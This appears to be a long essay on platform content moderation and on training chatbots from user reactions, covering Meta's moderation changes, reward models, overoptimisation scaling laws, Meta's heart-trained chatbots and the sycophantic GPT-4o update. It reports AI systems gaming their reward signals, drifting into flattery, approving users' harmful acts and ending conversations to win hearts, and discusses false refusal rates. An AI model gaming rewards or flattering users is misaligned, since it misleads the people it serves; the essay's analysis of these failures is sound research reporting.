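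These results conflict less than they seem to. The extension hid any post that at least two in ten people would probably consider toxic, while Nextdoor's filter had a much higher threshold. In Nextdoor's control group, only about one in 1,700 post views was of a post the filter would have hidden. Because these posts were so rare, removing nearly all of them could hardly change how much people used the site.

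A direct test would measure how engagement changes as content gets closer to breaking a rule, and neither study did this. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts on X got no more engagement than moderate ones, which is some evidence against a universal curve. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that some toxic content raises engagement on some platforms.

Zuckerberg also expected demotion to discourage people from making provocative posts. That works only if they notice that fewer people are seeing those posts. A publisher such as BuzzFeed watches its traffic and would soon notice, but an ordinary user might not. Nextdoor's filter did not reduce the number of offensive posts and comments that people wrote. The browser extension did make its users' own posts less toxic, but it never hid those posts, so the users were probably responding to the tone of what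 they read.

Facebook has since narrowed this remedy. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) describes making borderline content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it". A provocative post can still reach a large audience of people who don't mind it, which preserves much of the incentive to make one.

### Who got worse moderation

Facebook's moderation was weaker in some languages, and the worst known consequences were in Myanmar. Of the hate speech Facebook removed there in the last quarter of 2017, it found only 13% before users reported it. That figure rose to 63% within a year, after the company built a Burmese classifier and hired more people who knew the language. Zuckerberg admitted that Facebook had been too slow to start. The Oversight Board writes that failures to deal with hate speech on the platform contributed to real-world harm during the genocide of the Rohingya,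 a mostly Muslim minority.

Poor understanding of a language can also lead a platform to remove too much. Meta told the Board that the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", had led to more removals than any other word. Meta had treated it as praise whenever it appeared near the name of a person or group on its list of dangerous organisations, although people also use it in news reports and in mourning. After Meta followed most of the Board's advice on the word, the number of daily posts containing it with more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%.

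Meta also removed an Iranian protest slogan as a threat. The slogan can mean either "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei", and the Board persuaded the company that protesters were using it as political rhetoric.

Software also repeated reviewers' mistakes. Once a reviewer decides that an image breaks a rule, Meta can store it in a bank and automatically remove every matching copy. In one case, a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, so the system removed it whenever someone posted it. Meta later built a tool that looks for sudden rises in wrongful matches.

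Under Meta's cross-check system, posts from high-profile accounts got extra review before they could be removed. A reasonable argument for this is that a wrongful removal affects more people when the account has millions of followers, but a harmful post from such an account also reaches more people while it waits for review. The Oversight Board found that Meta had run the system unfairly and put ordinary users at a disadvantage.

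Some moderation decisions involved a platform's most senior executives. In May 2020 Zuckerberg explained why Facebook would leave up President Trump's posts about protests in Minnesota. The company had read a reference to the National Guard as a warning about state action, and Zuckerberg thought people needed to know if the government was planning to use force. Facebook would be unlikely to read an ordinary user's posts so carefully.

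Extra review could also protect people with less power. The Oversight Board asked Meta to offer it to journalists in countries that repress the press, and Meta agreed in January 2026 to do this in part (Meta, *Oversight Board recommendations*, 2026).

### Meta's retreat in 2025

By late 2024 Meta was saying publicly that it removed too much content. The National News Desk's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly* quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as saying the company's error rates were "too high". In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that it was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes actions against large spam attacks.

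On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would change its approach. Hendrix (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, and the company's own later account describe these changes:

- Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and let users write Community Notes instead
- it would drop some restrictions on what people could say about subjects such as immigration and gender
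- it would search automatically for illegal and severe violations, but mostly wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones
- it would need to be more confident that a post broke a rule before removing it

In the video transcribed in Grabien's *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Changes to Meta’s Censorship and Misinformation Policies*, Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta's policy changes meant "we're gonna catch less bad stuff", but said Meta would also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

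FIRE, an American free-speech group that has received donations from Meta, welcomed nearly all of this. It argues that automated flagging always produces false alarms, and that a platform which chooses the fact-checkers becomes the "arbiter of the arbiter of truth". A note lets readers see a disputed claim along with a reply to it. FIRE also warns that people who feel censored may leave for smaller platforms where everyone agrees with them, and become more extreme there. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was pleased that Meta had recognised its automated systems' mistakes. EFF (2025) mentions reports that some of these mistakes led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

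EFF was much more critical of the new rules on speech, objecting that Meta was applying its new standard selectively and, in particular, allowing more speech against LGBTQ+ people. The Oversight Board asked Meta to work out how the changes might harm LGBTQ+ people, including minors, and users outside the West, and to report on this every six months. Waiting for users to report content also has a practical drawback. In Nextdoor's first trial, the filter could hide a comment only after someone had reported it. Most people had already seen the comment by then, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%.

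Meta's own figures show fewer enforcement mistakes. US mistakes had fallen by half by the end of March 2025, and by more than 75% according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Worldwide, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct by mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's report on the third quarter of 2025 still counted nearly 53 million wrongful removals across the two platforms, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts this at less than 0.1% of everything people posted.

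It is harder to tell how much more harmful content people saw. Meta measures this by prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. In the first quarter after the announcement, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Most other categories stayed about the same. By mid-2026 violent and graphic content had reached 0.20–0.21%, but Meta had since changed how reviewers label its samples, and it attributes the latest rise to world events. So these figures don't show that the 2025 changes tripled the violent content people saw.

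A more serious problem is that prevalence measures only content that the current rules forbid. If Meta stops banning a certain insult, posts containing it drop out of the figure even if they become more common.

EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down 54% from 7.4 million a year earlier. If one or two removals in ten had been mistakes, avoiding every mistake would have cut the total by only 10–20%. Hateful posts may have had a higher error rate than average, and people may have posted fewer of them. But much of the fall probably came from looser rules or from leaving up posts that still broke the rules.

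### Community Notes and language models

Community Notes, which Meta copied from X, let users add context to a post they think is misleading. Other users rate each note, and it appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the notes. It also means a false claim may get no note if raters can't agree, or may get one only after most readers have seen the post.

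Meta began testing notes in the United States in early 2025. Its report for that quarter lists where users can write them but gives no figures on whether they reduce false beliefs or the spread of false posts, so readers can't judge from it whether the notes do better or worse than the fact-checkers they replaced. The Oversight Board has advised Meta to delay notes in some countries until it can show that they won't put users at risk, and in June 2026 Meta agreed to follow this advice in part.

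Meta is also replacing many of its human reviewers. By mid-2026 language models had taken over half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. This could spare reviewers some very distressing work, though they lose their jobs. It should also make large-scale review cheaper, which would make it easier to check 11 million flags.

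Accounts differ on whether Meta's newer moderation systems are more accurate than people. Meta says they make 13% fewer mistakes on average and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that some teams have lost up to half of their staff or more. Harrison Dupré reports both accounts, which could both be true, because an average across all posts can hide poor results in languages with few posts. Meta's figures would be more convincing if it published them separately for each language.

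### What to test on generated content

Each of these failures suggests a prediction about generative AI that could turn out to be wrong:

- If few requests to a chatbot are harmful, a filter that catches most of them will also cause many false refusals, in which the model turns down an acceptable request. Testers need to count both kinds of mistake, since a refusal rate alone is no more informative than a removal count.
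- If engagement rises near the line, a model trained on users' reactions should drift towards whatever its rules barely allow. Researchers could train copies of one model under stricter and looser rules and see whether each drifts towards its own line.
- A chatbot's safeguards should be less accurate in languages with less training data. Researchers can check this by translating the same requests and counting both harmful answers and false refusals.
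- User reports should work even less well for private chats than they did on Nextdoor, because often the only person who sees a bad reply is the user, who may have liked it.
- Removal should deter people who post generated content less than it deterred Facebook's commenters, because they can make another version in seconds. A platform could test this by comparing what both groups post in the week after a removal.

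## How a chatbot is trained on its users' reactions

A ranked feed chooses among posts that people have already made. A chatbot company can use the same kind of prediction to change what its product writes next. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The company logs conversations between users and the current version of the chatbot.
2. It labels each reply by what the user did afterwards, such as tapping a heart or leaving.
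3. It trains a reward model to predict those labels.
4. It uses the reward model's scores to pick the best of several candidate replies, or to retrain the chatbot so that it writes more replies like the high-scoring ones.
5. It runs an A/B test of the new version against the old one.
6. If the new version wins, the company releases it, logs its conversations and starts again.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *CharacterFlywheel* that companies publish little about how they use people's reactions to train chatbots meant for company or fun. Their paper, from Meta, is one of the exceptions. Most of the other evidence from live products comes from another Meta paper and an earlier one from the start-up Chai Research.

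### Turning behaviour into labels

The labels involve some guesswork. Chai, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, tried three kinds, described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). Depending on the label, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking, didn't press the button for a different reply, or gave it enough stars out of four. All three are cheap because the company doesn't have to pay anyone to judge the replies.

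Each of these signals can be wrong about a particular reply. Someone may keep talking because the chatbot has just misunderstood them. According to MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, an account of the role-play app Talkie, people press "regenerate" mostly at turning points in a story, because they want to get the moment right. Chai would have labelled every reply they replaced as a failure. Star ratings on Chai didn't help much in telling a good reply from a very good one, because 84% of them were the full four stars.

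*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers used heart reactions as a training signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and select a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Every other reply is labelled zero, whether it was useless or the user just didn't bother to react. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for example, will probably paste it and leave. Hearts clustered in conversations where people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, so a model trained on hearts learns mostly about those conversations.

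Hearts were preferred to thumbs-ups partly because hearts correlated more strongly with return visits. If a user's share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot would probably give it more hearts and come back more often.

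### The two formulas

The formula for training a reward model depends on whether the company has comparisons or single reactions.

Suppose a paid annotator reads two replies to the same message and picks one. The usual choice here is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring reply a to reply b depends only on the gap between their scores:

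P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the conversation so far and r(x, a) is the reward model's score for reply a. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 5 to every score would not change the probability.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible across all the comparisons, with a as the reply that the annotator chose:

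Loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores 1 point higher than the other reply. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and training changes the scores more.

A heart belongs to a single reply, and the user never saw an alternative. In that case the company can train a classifier to predict whether the reaction will happen:

Loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)], where p = σ(u(x, y))

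Here y is the reply, u(x, y) is the classifier's raw score for it, and p is the predicted chance of a heart. The label s is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two terms counts for each reply. If the classifier predicts a 2% chance of a heart, the loss is 3.9 when the user leaves one and 0.02 when they don't.

About 0.1% of replies received a heart, so a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10% of the replies had hearts.

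It is also harder to work out what the user was reacting to when there is no second reply to compare. The heart might be for the last reply, for the whole conversation, or for some good news the user had just shared. To see how much the missing reply matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, threw away one reply from each pair and trained a classifier on the rest. Its accuracy at predicting which of two replies people would prefer was only 3% lower than that of a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs. But the labels in that test came from people who had compared two replies, and hearts may be a less reliable guide to what users prefer.

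### Picking the best of several replies

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the chatbot write several candidate replies and show the user only the one with the highest score. This method, which researchers call best-of-n sampling, doesn't change the chatbot itself. Chai used four candidates. Its chatbot ran on GPT-J, a small open language model that the company had trained further on novels because training it on ordinary conversations had made it bland.

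Chai then gave separate groups of new users different reward models for thirty days, and compared them with a group whose chatbot had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that produced the longest conversations had the smallest effect on retention. Two measures of engagement can therefore rank the same models differently, whether or not either reflects quality. Irvine and colleagues report conversations up to 70% longer and write that this "translates to" the 30% rise in retention, but the reward model behind the 30% figure lengthened conversations by only 17%.

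More training data increased the gain in conversation length, but slowly, by about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in examples. Factors unrelated to the writing also affected engagement. For example, an extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

Chai's researchers took long conversations and return visits as signs that the chatbot was captivating, but didn't report what its replies were like. Pang, Roller and colleagues examined replies in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). They used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an experimental Meta chatbot, and trained a separate reward model on each of several signals. Each reward model then picked the best of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for controversial or unfriendly content.

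| Signal | Lead over the original chatbot (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user answered with joy, in at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking made the chatbot more controversial, and the crowdworkers liked it no better than before. Pang and colleagues suggest that it was provoking people into answering. Facebook had rewarded provocative posts in much the same way by giving posts points for comments. Choosing replies that made people happy halved the controversial content, and the crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot.

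The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that each is based on about 200 replies. If so, the rise in unfriendly replies could easily be due to chance, but the fall in controversial ones under the joy signal probably isn't. Pang and colleagues warn, however, that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger about an injustice.

### How far a score can be pushed

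Using a reward model to pick the best of four replies changes a chatbot's output only modestly. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself a little after each batch of replies, and thousands of small changes can make it very different from the original. Researchers measure the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero if the new chatbot gives every possible reply the same probability as the old one did, and grows as the probabilities diverge. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 with four candidates.

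Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the distance grows. It would have cost too much to have people judge all the replies, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" judge and trained smaller ones, the proxies, to imitate it. Then they optimised a chatbot against a proxy and watched the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept going up. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R followed these curves:

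Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α describes how fast the replies improve at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors then lower the gold score. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, to show the shape of the curve.

| Candidates per reply | KL divergence | Gold score |
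|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

The first four candidate replies bring more than half of the possible improvement. Beyond about 1,400 candidates, adding more leads to replies that score higher on the proxy but lower with the gold judge.

Larger proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Developers often penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, but in these experiments the penalty worked much like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues also show that if the proxy's errors were only modest random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but never fall. Because it did fall, the errors must have been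 worse than that, perhaps the rare but very large ones that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on comparisons, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve fits their results.

How far a company can safely optimise a chatbot depends on how much data it has. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the achievable improvement grows roughly in line with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the developer lets the chatbot change, measured by KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, letting the chatbot change further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Extra data helps only a little because the formula uses the logarithm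 of M. Going from one million comparisons to ten million would raise the best achievable improvement by about 8%. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons.

All of these experiments used a model in place of people. The curves therefore show how a proxy drifts away from a fixed judge. They don't account for the possibility that the judge is also wrong, as when a user gives a heart to bad advice because it was flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation makes a chatbot more sycophantic if sycophantic replies are over-represented among those with high scores.

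### Weighing hearts against helpfulness

A company that wants more hearts, but not at any price, can reward other things too. Suppose a woman asks for help with an email to her landlord. Reply A repairs the weak argument in her second paragraph. Reply B repairs less of it, but tells her she is handling a horrible situation brilliantly. Reply A scores 0.80 on helpfulness and 0.20 on predicted hearts, and reply B scores 0.70 and 0.60. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and hearts have a weight of w, the totals are:

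A: 0.7 × 0.80 + w × 0.20 = 0.56 + 0.20w

B: 0.7 × 0.70 + w × 0.60 = 0.49 + 0.60w

When the weight on hearts, w, is 0.1, reply A scores 0.58 and reply B scores 0.55, so training favors replies like A. When w is 0.3, B scores 0.67 and A scores 0.62. B scores higher than A once w passes 0.175.

Han and colleagues trained Meta's system on helpfulness, safety and hearts as separate tasks rather than using this simple sum. Each task had its own reward model, set of prompts and weight, so no single reply had to do well on two scores at once. Hearts and helpfulness still competed for training effort, and a reply to a prompt in the hearts task could score well without being useful.

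### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in the weight given to users' heart reactions. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, the reward model for that task picked one, and training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like it. Training ran for about 10,000 steps. Meta then gave the three versions to randomly chosen users, with at least a million messages for each.

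| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

In a million messages, a 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000, a difference too large to be chance. The smaller gain is much less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. Even this range is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if every message were independent, when one user can leave many hearts.

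Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Those percentages don't mean much, since a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. The gap between the scores is easier to interpret. If the scores are still on the scale of the formula above, the gap of 0.07 at the lower weight means annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 52% of the time, and the gap of 0.25 at the higher weight means about 56%. So the version with the weight of 0.1 was nearly as helpful as the original, and the version with the higher weight was noticeably worse.

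People rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse, so the reward model gave low scores to some proper refusals. Han and colleagues tried filtering these examples out of its training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. Both versions trained on hearts broke safety rules slightly more often and made slightly fewer false refusals, as one would expect from raising the threshold on a filter.

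The version with the highest weight began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. In another conversation, the user said hello, and a version trained on hearts replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

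This happened because people tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned a real pattern, but the hearts came because the conversation was over. Training then produced a chatbot that steered conversations towards an end. Optimising for user approval probably reduced engagement here, because a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye should get fewer messages. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the reply also has a high helpfulness score.

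Apart from the goodbyes, the main change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Replies did not get longer. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. The extra hearts are therefore evidence of a warmer personality rather than better answers, though people who use a chatbot for company may reasonably value the warmth.

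Meta can also use the reward model without training the chatbot on it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Meta can therefore tell before a release whether a new version is likely to get more hearts, and block it if not. Han and colleagues advise against basing this decision on the score alone, because it mainly captures positive tone.

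### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta went further with the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues made engagement the goal for these characters. They built 15 versions, starting in January 2024, and tested the last eight on the public between August 2024 and April 2025. The main reward came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies, and signals from users supplemented it.

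Nie and colleagues measured the breadth and depth of engagement during each seven-day A/B test. Breadth is the average share of the test period in which a user was active. Depth is how much the active users did, such as the number of messages they sent. They also recorded a win rate, or how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. They calculated it separately for conversations with the public and for internal conversations, in which staff and contractors tried out the characters.

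| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

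Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth. That slightly overstates the result, as version 8 had a small fall in breadth, within the margin of error. Although only four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) raised both measures by more than chance would explain, the method clearly achieved its aim.

Version 12 is a case of overoptimisation in a live product. The reward model scored it as the best version yet on user traffic, with a win rate of 70.7%. But it won only 43.7% of the time against its predecessor on internal traffic, and engagement depth fell by 2.9% when real users got it. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the chatbot into kinds of reply that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They capped the win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal.

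There is little evidence for setting the ceiling at 65%. Version 11 had already exceeded 65% and done very well. Version 14 exceeded it after the ceiling was in place, and had the largest rise in breadth of any version. Version 12 stands out for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, while no other version had a gap of more than 11 points. Meta now also watches for such gaps, which seem to be a better warning sign, although the evidence for this comes from only one failure.

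The reward model was easy to over-optimise, which is unsurprising given its low accuracy. In one experiment, it matched a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When three annotators agreed, it matched their choice 71% of the time. It also went out of date quickly, and a version trained on data up to October 2024 was right only 51% of the time on live-chat comparisons from the next batch, in November.

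User signals had their own faults. Nie and colleagues found four biases that made models of them, including thumbs-ups, unsafe to optimise directly:

- People often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over useful questions.
- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the model favours flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's trouble with sycophancy.
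- Some activities get far more positive reactions than others, so the model can do well by recognising romantic role-play or image generation without judging the reply.
- The model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

Because of this, Meta used only two of these signals, thumbs-ups and whether the user continued within ten minutes, and only to help choose training examples.

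Training on conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, instead of older ones, raised depth by 10.6%. But repeating the loop can also pass one version's habits to the next, because the chatbot copies the style of earlier turns in a conversation. Nie and colleagues tested this by hiding all emojis from the reward model, so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training.

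The loop also included images. Letting users ask a character for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. Breadth rose another 2.1% with the next version, in which characters could send pictures without being asked, though that version also had other improvements.

### Which measures of quality improved

Meta's characters improved in some ways as the company optimised them for engagement. Replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. False refusals to users fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15, according to the report's detailed results; its main text gives lower figures but also shows a large fall. Long unbroken blocks of text became rarer. The characters also answered in the user's own language more often, with the rate for Spanish rising from 58% to 98% over the last three versions.

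Engagement training probably didn't cause most of these improvements. Meta tracked these faults separately, asked annotators to mark several of them, and added training data to correct them. Results were mixed on tasks that had little to do with chatting. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, against 68.0% for the Llama model it came from, and 66.6% on a coding test, against 86.0%. By version 14, the mathematics score had risen to 58.7%, but the coding score had fallen to 55.8%.

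None of these measures covers users' well-being. Nie and colleagues describe the characters as a place for "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they don't report whether people felt better, slept less, saw their friends more or regretted the time they spent. Their figure for positive sentiment describes the chatbot's replies, not users' moods. Han and colleagues and Irvine and colleagues don't measure well-being either, and their closest measure is how many users returned. A 19% rise in depth could mean that people enjoyed the characters more or that they found it harder to stop.

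Meta could fairly easily find out whether users are glad of the time they spent with the chatbot. It already assigns users to versions at random, so it would only need to ask some people in each group a few weeks later.

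## Flattery as a product of user approval

Meta's researchers decided that thumbs-ups were unsafe to optimise directly, partly because doing so would reward flattery. OpenAI included them in the reward for a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and released it in April 2025. That version is the best-known case of a chatbot becoming sycophantic, and OpenAI has explained in some detail what it thinks went wrong.

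### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI's engineers first tested them separately. These involved user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, among other things. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI describes this signal as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

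OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Giving hearts more weight had the same effect in the landlord email example.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe that test in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI tried a handful of candidate versions of the model on some of its users, who preferred the replies of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

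OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Employees who spoke to the Times remember a clearer warning. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user, and three said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the lack of a formal test for sycophancy explains only part of the failure, because OpenAI also had a specific objection from its own specialists and trusted the numbers instead, a decision it now calls wrong.

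OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

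OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a launch on the basis of testers' impressions, even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release.

Accounts of the cause differ. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to a single cause, training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI itself is more cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that each of the changes, including the one to memory, may have contributed. It has not published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so although the thumbs ratings are the main suspected cause, nobody outside the company can tell whether they would have caused the problem alone.

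In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Return visits would be a poor measure of that satisfaction, because users had also returned more often with HH.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how this affects people. The researchers first gave 11 models three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts. They then used a language model to check whether each reply approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

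The headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to mean percentage points. For the advice questions, the paper gives a human approval rate of 39% and labels each model with its difference from that rate. The differences average 48, so the models would have approved about 87% of the time if these are percentage points, but only about 58% if they are relative increases.

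On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate is zero by design. On the harmful acts, the models approved in 47% of the replies that took a clear side. For a typical model, only about 1,400 of the 6,560 replies about these acts did so. The rate for advice also leaves out replies that neither clearly approved nor disapproved.

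Three experiments then tested the effect on 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

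| Experiment | Participants | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, though a full point on a seven-point scale is still a lot for one short chat. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read or received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. A machine-like tone did not protect participants from the replies' influence. They trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much.

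The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral group. They compared people told they were right with people told they were wrong, so the difference could come from the flattery, the criticism or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. In the third experiment, the chatbot also received only one side of the conflict, and some participants may have deserved its support.

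The experiments are also very short. People stated their intentions right after a single conversation, with no follow-up to see whether they apologised. Someone who talks to a sycophantic chatbot every evening might become more convinced over time, or might learn to discount what it says.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison with people who used no AI. Their 1,510 participants first said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Before deciding, some talked to an ordinarily sycophantic chatbot, some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some used no chatbot.

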